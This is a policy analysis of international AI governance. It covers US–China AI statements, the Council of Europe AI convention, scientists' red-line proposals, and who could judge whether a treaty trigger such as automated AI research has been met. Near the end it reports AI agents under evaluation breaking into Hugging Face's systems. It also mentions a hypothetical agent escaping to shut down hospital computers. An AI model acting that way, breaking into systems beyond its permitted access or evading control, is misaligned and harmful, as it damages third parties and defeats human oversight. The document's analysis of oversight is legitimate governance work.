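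The statements have not become more binding either. Both governments published the Lima sentence, but only one has described the military part of the Shenzhen understanding. None of the three statements gives outsiders any authority.

The stronger case for growth rests on the dialogue and the channel, because Lima set up neither. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". Officials who meet regularly could in time draw up the missing definitions, as American and Soviet naval delegations did when they discussed actual incidents each year. In a Chinese assessment, Fudan University (2026) is similarly hopeful about long-term cooperation and credits the May summit with moving AI talks into a more pragmatic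 framework.

It is too early to tell whether this is happening. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account of that meeting nor Bessent's interview mentions the separate session that both governments had promised for November. The two countries had agreed to AI talks once before, at Woodside, and held a single session before the American administration changed.

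In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Cornell University political scientist Sarah Kreps gave a reason to expect slow progress. Both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as central to their competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". That would explain why they have widened the subject instead of defining terms, since widening it requires neither to give anything up.

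### Calls that nobody answered

The two countries have a long record of agreements on preventing military accidents. In November 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi announced two non-binding memoranda. One encouraged the two militaries to notify each other of major activities, and the other set rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft that meet. In September 2015 the governments added an annex on encounters between aircraft and another on using their defence telephone link in a crisis. These texts hardened at first, becoming more detailed within a year.

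They did not prevent dangerous flying. In October 2023 the US Defense Department said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before. China replies that the American aircraft should not have been flying so close to its coast. The two governments had agreed on detailed rules for such encounters but could not agree on whether pilots were following them, and they had no arbiter to settle the dispute.

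The talks were easy to stop. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military meetings, including the yearly review of safety at sea. The cancellations came when tension was high and the meetings were most needed. The US Navy faced a similar choice in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and still went to its review in Moscow.

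On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined the call, although the crisis annex had been in place for more than seven years. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. By contrast, in 1973 Nixon answered Brezhnev's first complaint about the broken ceasefire within 34 minutes.

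Chinese officials are cautious about crisis channels because, they have long argued, such channels reassure American forces that they can operate safely close to China, which might encourage them to take more risks. This objection is weaker for AI, where the danger can come from a laboratory in either country. China might therefore answer a call about a runaway AI system even if it would refuse one about a balloon.

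Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Xi still met Trump and spoke in favour of cooperation on AI safety, which is a small sign that the AI talks can survive a dispute. Taiwan would be a harder test, since it was behind the suspensions of both 2022 and July 2024, and Xi warned Trump in Shenzhen to avoid major disruptions over it. If the incident channel depends on good relations, it could be closed when an alert is most needed.

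In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News. They had already adopted an annex on that subject in 2015, so the memorandum appears to repeat an earlier commitment rather than extend it, unless the new text requires each side to answer the other's calls.

### The signs so far

| Statement | Dated mandate | Numbers | Checking | Signatures that matter | Wording reused in binding law |
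|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | No | No | No | Both leaders, unsigned | No; the American statute had earlier roots |
| Dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Next talks due by November, none on a treaty | No | No | Both governments, in separate texts | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No | No | No | Both leaders, by the American account | No |

All three statements have the support of the two states closest to automating AI research, which is true of few other AI texts. As with the US–Soviet statements, though, this support does little to predict whether a treaty will follow when only two governments are involved. Judging by the US–Soviet record, the Lima sentence is the most likely of the three to become a treaty, because both governments could sign a binding version without changing their plans, but such a treaty would not restrain AI research.

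The incident channel is more relevant to a triggered agreement and is also the easiest to improve. Without giving up any research, the governments could publish one text that lists reportable events, names an office on each side and sets a deadline for replying. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

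## From the OECD AI Principles to the Council of Europe convention

Governments have followed a non-binding AI text with a treaty only once. In May 2019 the OECD adopted a set of AI principles. Five years later the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The convention's definition of AI comes almost word for word from the OECD. But too few governments have ratified the convention for it to take effect, and even if it did, it would not cover most automated AI research.

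### Two organisations in May 2019

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles, on inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, robustness and accountability, and five recommendations on national policy. More than 50 experts prepared the text in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. All 36 OECD members and six other countries signed up to it, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments that governments should do their best to carry out.

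A month later, the G20 adopted the substance of the OECD AI Principles, which brought in China and Russia. In an annex, the G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations. The principles mostly concern what companies and others who build or run AI systems should do, while the recommendations concern what governments should do. The governments were evidently more willing to endorse duties for others than for themselves. G20 ministers added that the principles were non-binding.

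The Council of Europe began work on a treaty shortly before the OECD adopted its AI Principles. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty to a ministers' meeting in Helsinki on 16 and 17 May 2019, which recognised the need to examine a legal framework for AI. The OECD adopted its principles on 22 May. The ministers may well have known roughly what was in them, because an OECD committee had approved the draft in March, but they did not need them to start work. The OECD had not proposed a treaty.

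### Five years of drafting

In September 2019 the Council of Europe's ministers set up a committee to study whether a treaty was feasible. Its report, published in December 2020, compared an ordinary convention, which would impose fairly concrete duties and give rights to individuals, with a framework convention, which would set out broad principles and leave states considerable discretion over how to apply them. According to Stoyanova, the committee saw three advantages in a framework convention. It would avoid detailed rules that might be premature, it would avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to be bound by it. Officials were therefore already considering, before drafting began, whether to accept less specific content in return for a binding treaty.

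A second committee negotiated the text in ten plenary sessions between 2022 and March 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part, as did 68 representatives of civil society and industry, according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). A smaller drafting group met privately to settle the contentious points, so little is publicly known about which governments asked for which exceptions.

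While these talks were under way, the OECD changed its definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition described a system that pursues "human-defined objectives". The new version covers explicit or implicit objectives, describes a system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, and adds "content" to the list of outputs to include generative AI. An OECD committee approved the change on 16 October 2023, and the organisation's governing council adopted it on 8 November. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the European Union was expected to put the definition into its own AI rules, and the AI Act contains nearly the same sentence.

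The treaty's negotiators also used the new definition, partly so that different countries' laws would share the same terms. Other international processes had some influence on the OECD too, which had replaced "real" with "physical" partly to align its text with theirs.

The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

### What carried over

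The text of the convention, published by the Council of Europe (2024), covers most of the same subjects as the OECD principles.

| Subject | OECD Recommendation | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Outputs that "can influence" physical or virtual environments | Article 2: outputs that "may influence" them |
| Human rights and autonomy | AI actors "should respect" them | Articles 4 and 7: each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" to that end |
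| Knowing that one is dealing with an AI | AI actors should make people aware of it | Article 15: each party "shall seek to ensure" notice, "as appropriate for the context" |
| Challenging a decision | AI actors should give affected people the information they need | Article 14: each party provides information and a way to complain, in support of remedies its other obligations require |
| Safety | Systems "should be robust, secure and safe" | Article 12: each party takes measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliability |
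| Accountability and risk | AI actors "should be accountable" and manage risks continuously | Articles 9 and 16: each party ensures accountability and has measures to identify, document and monitor risks |
| Inclusive growth | The first principle | No article; the preamble mentions prosperity and sustainable development |

The main change is that the OECD told developers and users directly what they should do, whereas the convention obliges states to have measures in place. The phrase "adopt or maintain" makes this obligation easier to meet. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a state may rely on laws it already has, and its measures may include guidance that is not legally binding. A government could therefore, in some cases, fulfil a treaty obligation with a voluntary code.

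The convention is weaker on safety than the OECD principles. The OECD expected AI systems to be safe throughout their lifecycle, and on 3 May 2024 it added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The convention's article on reliability contains no similar provision. The negotiators held their last plenary session in March, before the OECD made this addition, but they could have come up with the idea themselves.

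The convention's definition of an AI system is the best evidence of the OECD's influence, because the explanatory report names the OECD as the source. Shared words such as "transparency" and "accountability" are weaker evidence. The drafters would almost certainly have included transparency without the OECD, since they also took account of a UNESCO recommendation, a G7 code of conduct, the AI Act and several of the Council of Europe's own texts, and drew inspiration from the Bletchley Declaration.

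### Companies, security and research

Article 3 narrows the treaty considerably. A party must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, it must address the risks but may choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch government's treaty database records three choices so far (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Norway will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the European Union will apply the principles through the AI Act. Stoyanova concludes from the published drafts that the level of protection fell during the negotiations, not least because the drafters eventually decided to regulate private actors only indirectly.

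Parties also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. National defence falls outside the convention altogether. A government could therefore take its most advanced AI project out of the convention by moving it into its defence ministry.

The convention's most important exclusion for AI research automation is Article 3(3), which exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use".

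Suppose a company trains a model, keeps it in-house, and uses thousands of copies to design a successor. Nobody outside the company can use the successor yet, so the work on it is exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers the model doing the research. A lawyer could argue that this model has been "made available" because the company's own staff use it, though the more natural reading is that the words refer to release. The successor may already have helped to design the next model by the time its release brings it within the treaty.

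An exception covers testing "or similar activities" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would probably apply to a test in which an AI agent escaped and shut down a hospital's computers, but not to a quiet training run that doubled the pace of a company's research. A party could reasonably argue that the exception should cover such research too, because losing control of the resulting system would threaten many people's right to life. But the convention has no arbiter, so each party would decide for itself whether to accept this argument. The European Union's declaration gives little reason to expect that the EU would, since it refers to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems and does not mention developing them.

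The drafters expressly exempted one duty from the convention's research exclusion. Under Article 25, the parties "shall, as appropriate," exchange information on AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that have arisen "in research contexts". This resembles a duty to notify, but it sets no deadline and lists no events that must be reported, and "as appropriate" lets a government decide that it has nothing to report.

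Article 16 of the convention contains something close to a trigger. If a party considers certain uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must assess whether they need a moratorium or a ban. Each party judges for itself whether the condition is met, and if so, it only has to make an assessment. The clause also concerns uses of AI, so it would not naturally apply to research.

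### Twenty-one signatures and two ratifications

When the convention opened for signature, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's secretary general, hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). After a year, 16 countries and the European Union had signed the convention, but none had ratified it, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. Twenty countries have now signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. China did not take part in the negotiations and has not signed.

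The European Union was the first to ratify the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records a second ratification, by Bosnia and Herzegovina, on 28 October. The Council of Europe listed no others over the next four weeks.

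The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. Only Bosnia and Herzegovina's counts towards those three so far, because the European Union is not a member state. At least two of the three ratifications still needed must come from other member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. If the last required ratification came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

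### Did the rules become harder?

With the Council of Europe convention, governments turned recommendations into legal duties, which are obligations in the sense Abbott and colleagues use. A state that broke them would be responsible to the other parties. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The only reservation allowed is one for federal states. The OECD's committee, by contrast, reports on the overall progress of its recommendation.

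Stoyanova also defends the convention against the charge that general wording makes it weak. The treaty requires consistency with human rights law, and its principles could help judges decide what that law means for AI. The European Court of Human Rights regularly looks at other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments are binding. Over time, case law could supply some of the precision the negotiators left out. That case law would not apply to the United States, Canada or Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

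Critics argue that governments gave up substance to make the convention legally binding. Some of the best evidence is the statement in the explanatory report that no provision is intended to create new human rights obligations. A state that already protects human rights reasonably well may have to change very little, which makes the treaty shallow in the sense used by Downs and colleagues. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, and any party can leave with about three months' notice.

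The critics seem to have the stronger argument on AI research, because the negotiators left nearly all of it out of the treaty. The treaty may prove more useful to a person refused a loan or a visa by software.

A protocol on automated research is at least possible, because the convention's preamble provides for further instruments on specific issues and its parties are to consider supplementing it. The ozone agreements also developed by adding to an initial convention. But China could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if it were invited with the consent of every existing party.

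### The privacy precedent

The same two organisations had earlier produced a similar pair of texts on personal data. The OECD adopted privacy guidelines in September 1980, and the Council of Europe opened a binding data protection convention for signature in January 1981. Four months is far too short for the convention to have grown out of the guidelines, so the order of the dates is misleading. The two organisations had developed the same ideas in parallel, and the Council of Europe had already passed non-binding resolutions on data banks in 1973 and 1974.

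The 1981 convention applied to the private sector as well as to governments, without the choice that the AI convention allows. It did not enter into force until October 1985, so the present delay is not unusual. The United States accepted the OECD guidelines but never joined the convention. The guidelines still spread widely, and Project DISCO credits them with underlying many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. The OECD's AI definition has spread in much the same way. It has already taken effect in the AI Act, while the AI convention still lacks the ratifications it needs.

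### The five signs

In 2019 the OECD text showed few signs that it would lead to a treaty. It contained no mandate to negotiate one and no numerical limits. A committee was to monitor how governments carried it out, but nobody could inspect a particular government's conduct. The United States had signed up, while China supported the principles only in their G20 form. The fifth sign, the reuse of wording in binding law, is the clearest, but it appeared years later.

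The Council of Europe still produced a treaty because it supplied its own mandate and its members had agreed to keep the obligations general. The American and Soviet governments also found it easiest to sign treaties that required little change. The signs may predict demanding treaties better than they predict treaties of any kind, but no demanding AI treaty exists yet to test this.

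## Scientists' communiqués and scientific bodies as judges of a trigger

Under the Council of Europe's convention, each party judges for itself whether a condition applies. A triggered agreement would need an arbiter whose findings other governments would believe, and scientists are the obvious candidates.

In AI diplomacy, some scientists already propose rules that governments might adopt, and others sit on bodies that governments created to assess the evidence. To judge well whether a trigger has been met, a scientific body needs expertise, the ability to examine the AI systems in question, and the trust of governments even when they dislike its answer.

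### The Beijing red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are private meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell convened the first with Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. According to IDAIS, they met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, and called for coordinated global action on AI safety.

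They were much more specific in Beijing the following March. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants wanted to rule out any system that could "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which included creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Their other red lines were seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving developers or regulators.

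Read literally, the Beijing statement requires both human approval and human assistance. If a manager approves a research project and an AI system then builds its own successor with no help from the staff, the system has crossed the line. On this reading, the statement prohibits AI from reaching the research automation milestone. But the signatories didn't define "assistance", and a company could argue that an engineer who reads a weekly summary is assisting.

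The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic signed. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. The organisers wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which did not commit them to any action.

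Ten weeks later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit used similar words. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) listed "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" among the capabilities that could pose severe risks. Both texts contain the phrase "explicit human approval", so the ministers' drafters may have drawn on the Beijing statement. But safety testers had been using "autonomous replication and adaptation" since 2023, and two groups could easily have thought of requiring human approval independently.

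The ministers' version is also much weaker. It describes a risk, while the scientists had wanted a ban. It leaves out "assistance", so a company could satisfy the wording by approving its system's work, even if no human took part in it. It also leaves out the sentence about creating new systems, and China did not sign it. None of the AI summit texts contains the ban.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control over AI in a framework that China's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025.

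### From bans to thresholds

The scientists met again in Venice in September 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they said developers should show their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. This would put the burden of proof on developers, so an inspector who couldn't tell whether a system was dangerous would not have to let it through. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate the checking.

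The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, produced a text closer to a triggered agreement. In this text, published by Tsinghua University in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the scientists ask governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would "trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release". They ask for these thresholds to be put into a "legal compact" because they consider voluntary commitments insufficient. They also note that the delays would not necessarily be permanent.

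Governments can accept a temporary delay more easily than a ban, and hacking ability is easier to measure than the automation of research. However, delaying a system's release would not stop a company from using it internally. The London signatories mentioned loss of control only as a further risk that governments should prepare for.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a larger campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* lists OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba among the signatories and gives a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons as an example of a red line.

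Governments have less than four weeks left to reach such an agreement. The campaign may still have influenced the agenda, since, according to IISD, Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities at a UN dialogue in July 2026. Its organisers have since narrowed their request. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued on 24 September, three organisations urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

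### What Pugwash contributed

The best-known precedent for these dialogues is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. They first met in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Historians credit the conferences with helping to bring about the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

Their influence on the test ban is the easier of the two to trace. In September 1962, scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could sit on Soviet soil without foreign staff. That December, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three of them, along with two or three inspections a year, but the United States wanted more inspections. The two governments eventually left underground tests out of the treaty, so they didn't need the detectors.

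The scientists may have contributed more to the missile defence treaty. American participants spent much of the 1960s telling Soviet colleagues that defences would lead the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected this argument at a summit in 1967, but five years later his government signed the treaty. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that the scientists helped change Soviet minds. The Soviet government had other reasons to sign, such as the cost of competing with American defences.

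This kind of persuasion depends on whether the participants can reach their leaders. Some of the Chinese participants in the AI dialogues probably can. Three who signed the Beijing statement, Fu Ying, Yao and State Council adviser Xue Lan, are leading figures in the association that represents China's AI safety institutions abroad, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. But Pugwash scientists never had to rule that one of their governments had crossed a line, and their discussions might have been much less open if they had.

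### The bodies that assess AI

The countries at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the edition published in February 2026 and had full discretion over its content.

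The people who write the report have no right to examine unreleased models, so they depend on what companies and researchers disclose. According to *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, in the newsletter equitablefutures (2026), China backed the 2026 edition but the United States declined to. Without American support, the report would be harder to use as the basis for a finding against an American company, though the science would be the same.

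Government testing institutes can see more. The British and American institutes have tested some models before release, by agreement with the companies. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, ten countries and the European Union backed cooperation between such institutes in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*. A network of institutes, which includes the United States but not China, first met in San Francisco that November. Its members have run joint testing exercises, including one on AI agents in 2025. In December 2025, they dropped the word "safety" from the network's name.

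A single institute can quickly prompt a political response. On 29 November 2026, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next day Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" of four guardrails to keep humans in control. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said nations must urgently agree on that principle. But he had wanted to broker a global agreement since September, so the letter probably supported a plan he already had.

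The UN General Assembly created the third body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or employer. They review existing research on non-military AI and publish a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", and can issue shorter briefs when they see fit. The resolution does not entitle them to test a model or demand a company's records.

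The Assembly approved the panel's membership in early 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against and China in favour. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* quotes an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, who called the panel "a significant overreach" and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. The panel still includes two American and two Chinese experts. The United States also sent a White House adviser to the July dialogue where the panel presented its work, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

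The most recent brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concerns an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep more capable agents under control. It published the brief on 21 September, so it can evidently work fast.

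But they could not order their own investigation. The company chose its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR said its review would be brief and would answer only specific questions. An arbiter that had to rely on such reviews would learn mainly what the developer chose to show about a dangerous system.

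### The Geneva experts and the test ban

In July 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether governments could detect secret nuclear tests. After seven weeks they agreed on a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships that, with some inspections on the ground, could detect explosions as small as five kilotons. The next day President Eisenhower proposed treaty talks, which opened that October.

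The agreement lasted only a few months. The experts had based their conclusions about underground explosions largely on data from one American test in 1957. The United States carried out more tests in October 1958, and the results suggested that telling explosions from earthquakes with the network would be harder than expected. When American negotiators presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side suspected them of trying to escape an inconvenient finding. Another group of experts met late that year and could not agree.

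The Geneva experts had never settled how to revise their conclusions. An AI agreement would face this problem sooner, because AI systems quickly outgrow the tests researchers write for them. If replacing an outdated test requires reopening the treaty, any government that benefits from the old test can refuse.

Scientists later had far longer to prepare. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could share earthquake data. Its members did not have to decide whether there should be a test ban. They ran a trial exchange of data in 1984, a more ambitious one in 1991, and from January 1995 a prototype of the whole seismic system, with a data centre near Washington.

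Governments began negotiating a comprehensive test ban only in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended, and opened it for signature in September 1996. The group's eighteen years of technical work had not persuaded them to negotiate, but it gave them a tested way to check compliance once they wanted a treaty. Its trial networks became the basis for the treaty's seismic monitoring. For AI, the testing institutes could likewise run trial assessments of research automation now, before any government has agreed to act on the results.

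The treaty also separates measuring from judging. Its data centre reports when and where an event occurred, and each government decides whether it was a nuclear explosion. A government that suspects one can request an inspection. A 51-member council then has 96 hours to decide, and approval takes 30 votes, so the suspected state has no veto. Nobody has used this procedure, because the treaty is not in force. The United States and China are among the countries that have not ratified it. The monitoring network is running anyway, and it detected all six North Korean tests.

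### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to a binding agreement that scientists can tighten. In 1987 its parties agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. They also agreed to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, based on reports from expert panels. After the first reports, they decided in June 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996.

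The parties, not the panels, changed the limits, and they had made it unusually easy to do so. Two-thirds of them can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the change binds even those that voted against it, without a new round of ratification. In practice they have always reached consensus, perhaps partly because a government that might lose a vote has a reason to compromise.

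The ozone scientists had some advantages that AI assessors lack. They could measure the ozone layer without asking the chemical companies for permission. Industry experts on the technology panel could also explain which substitutes were ready, and those substitutes made strict limits affordable. By contrast, a company that stops automating its research has no substitute that offers the same advantage over its rivals.

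The ozone reviews also take place every four years, whatever the panels find. This avoids arguments about whether it is time to meet, but four years would be far too long for AI. An AI agreement could schedule a review every few months and include a separate trigger for urgent ones.

### What an arbiter needs

These cases suggest four requirements for an arbiter that decides whether AI has reached a milestone:

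- **Access.** It needs the right to test unreleased models and to see how a company uses them internally.
- **A set method.** The agreement has to name the test, the result that counts as reaching the milestone, and a way to replace the test when it becomes outdated.
- **A deadline.** Without one, the government under suspicion can delay the finding until it no longer matters.
- **Protection from veto.** No single government, and no company, should be able to block the finding.

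| Body | Access | Set method | Deadline | Protection from veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | None of its own | Review of evidence, with no test to pass or fail | Yearly edition, none for a ruling | Good; the authors control the content |
| Network of testing institutes | Some, by agreement with companies | Joint exercises, but no agreed threshold | None | Poor; each institute answers to its government |
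| UN scientific panel | None | Review of existing research | Yearly report, none for a ruling | Good on content, though the Assembly may end its mandate |
| Test-ban treaty, for comparison | Its own monitoring stations | Yes | 96 hours to decide on an inspection | Good; 30 of 51 votes |

None of the AI bodies could judge today whether a trigger has been met. The two that governments can't easily overrule have no access to unreleased models, and the institutes with some access belong to governments. In the September call, leaders mentioned "qualified evaluators", but the President of the Republic of Finland published no definition of who would qualify.

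It might help to have the institutes test the models and the UN panel rule on whether the results met the threshold. But the United States belongs to the institutes' network and voted against the panel, while China supported the panel and is outside the network. A group of three institutes, one American, one Chinese and one from a country both trust, might be more acceptable, although the United States and China would each have to let the other see some of its most valuable technology.

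Governments could also make up for limited access by shifting the burden of proof, as the scientists at Venice proposed. If a company refused the arbiter access, the agreement could treat the milestone as reached. This would give companies a strong incentive to cooperate, though it would penalise a company that refused only because it feared espionage. In the United States, such a finding would bind the company only if American law gave it effect.

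The agreement would also have to specify how certain the arbiter must be. The UN panel warned in its first report that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). An arbiter that waited for proof might therefore rule too late, but if it ruled on weak evidence, it would sometimes stop harmless research, and governments would trust it less.

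### Would a trigger politicise the science?

Scientists on assessment panels can speak fairly freely because nothing happens automatically when they publish. If a panel's finding could halt the work of the world's most valuable companies, governments would care much more about who sat on it and how it reached its conclusions.

Climate science shows how politics might make it harder for a scientific body to judge a trigger. Governments approve the summaries that the UN's climate panel writes for policymakers. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that this approval has become increasingly difficult as climate change has become more politicised. This has happened even though the summaries trigger no duties.

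The AI panel has weaknesses that an unhappy government could exploit. Oweke notes that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, and that the founding resolution did not specify how the panel would adopt its working rules. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, both signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Bengio also helped to found the scientists' dialogues and chairs the International AI Safety Report. He has the expertise for all these roles, but if he ruled that a company had crossed a red line, the company's government would point out that he had campaigned for that line.

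One reply is that separating the science from decisions hasn't kept it free of politics. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political, but the United States still voted against the panel's members. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) also criticises the panel's definition of AI as political because it leaves out the people who build the systems.

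Governments can also reduce the pressure by making the political choices themselves beforehand. They would set the threshold and the consequence in the agreement, and the arbiter would decide only the factual question of whether a system had passed the test. Scientists who had campaigned for the threshold could leave that ruling to others.

This division of labour suits the test ban better than it suits AI. Locating an explosion requires little judgement, but deciding whether a system did research "without human help" requires a good deal, and that judgement would come under pressure. The objection is stronger when more depends on the answer. If a positive finding only obliged governments to meet within a few days, they would have much less reason to fight over it than if it halted research, and scientists could more safely judge whether the trigger had been met.

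## How the United States can bind itself

Even if an international arbiter found that an American company had automated AI research, the company might have no legal duty to respond. That would depend on American law, and partly on how the United States had joined the agreement. A president can make a promise to another government in four ways, which differ in whose consent the president needs and how easily a successor can withdraw.

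### Four kinds of promise

The Constitution describes only one of the four, the treaty. The president negotiates it, two thirds of the senators present must consent, and the president then ratifies it. The Senate consented to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe by 90 votes to 4 in November 1991.

A president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 with the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. Shortly before the agreement expired in October 1977, each government announced that it would keep observing the limits, which then became a political commitment rather than a binding one.

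Presidents also make some binding agreements alone, as Nixon did with Incidents at Sea, but the limits of this power are uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists recent agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine, for which the State Department cited only the president's constitutional powers. The Supreme Court has upheld agreements of this kind that settled financial claims but has said little about other subjects.

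A political commitment needs no consent from Congress. The State Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), cite the Helsinki Final Act as an example of a document with political weight that is not an international agreement.

| Form | Who must consent | Example | How long it lasts | How a later president can leave |
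|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of senators present | Conventional forces treaty, 1990 | No end date | 150 days' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Both houses, by majority | Interim Agreement, 1972 | Five years | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Agreement on the president's authority | Nobody else | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Three years, renewed automatically | Six months' notice |
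| Political commitment | Nobody else | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | As long as governments keep it | At any time, without breaking the law |

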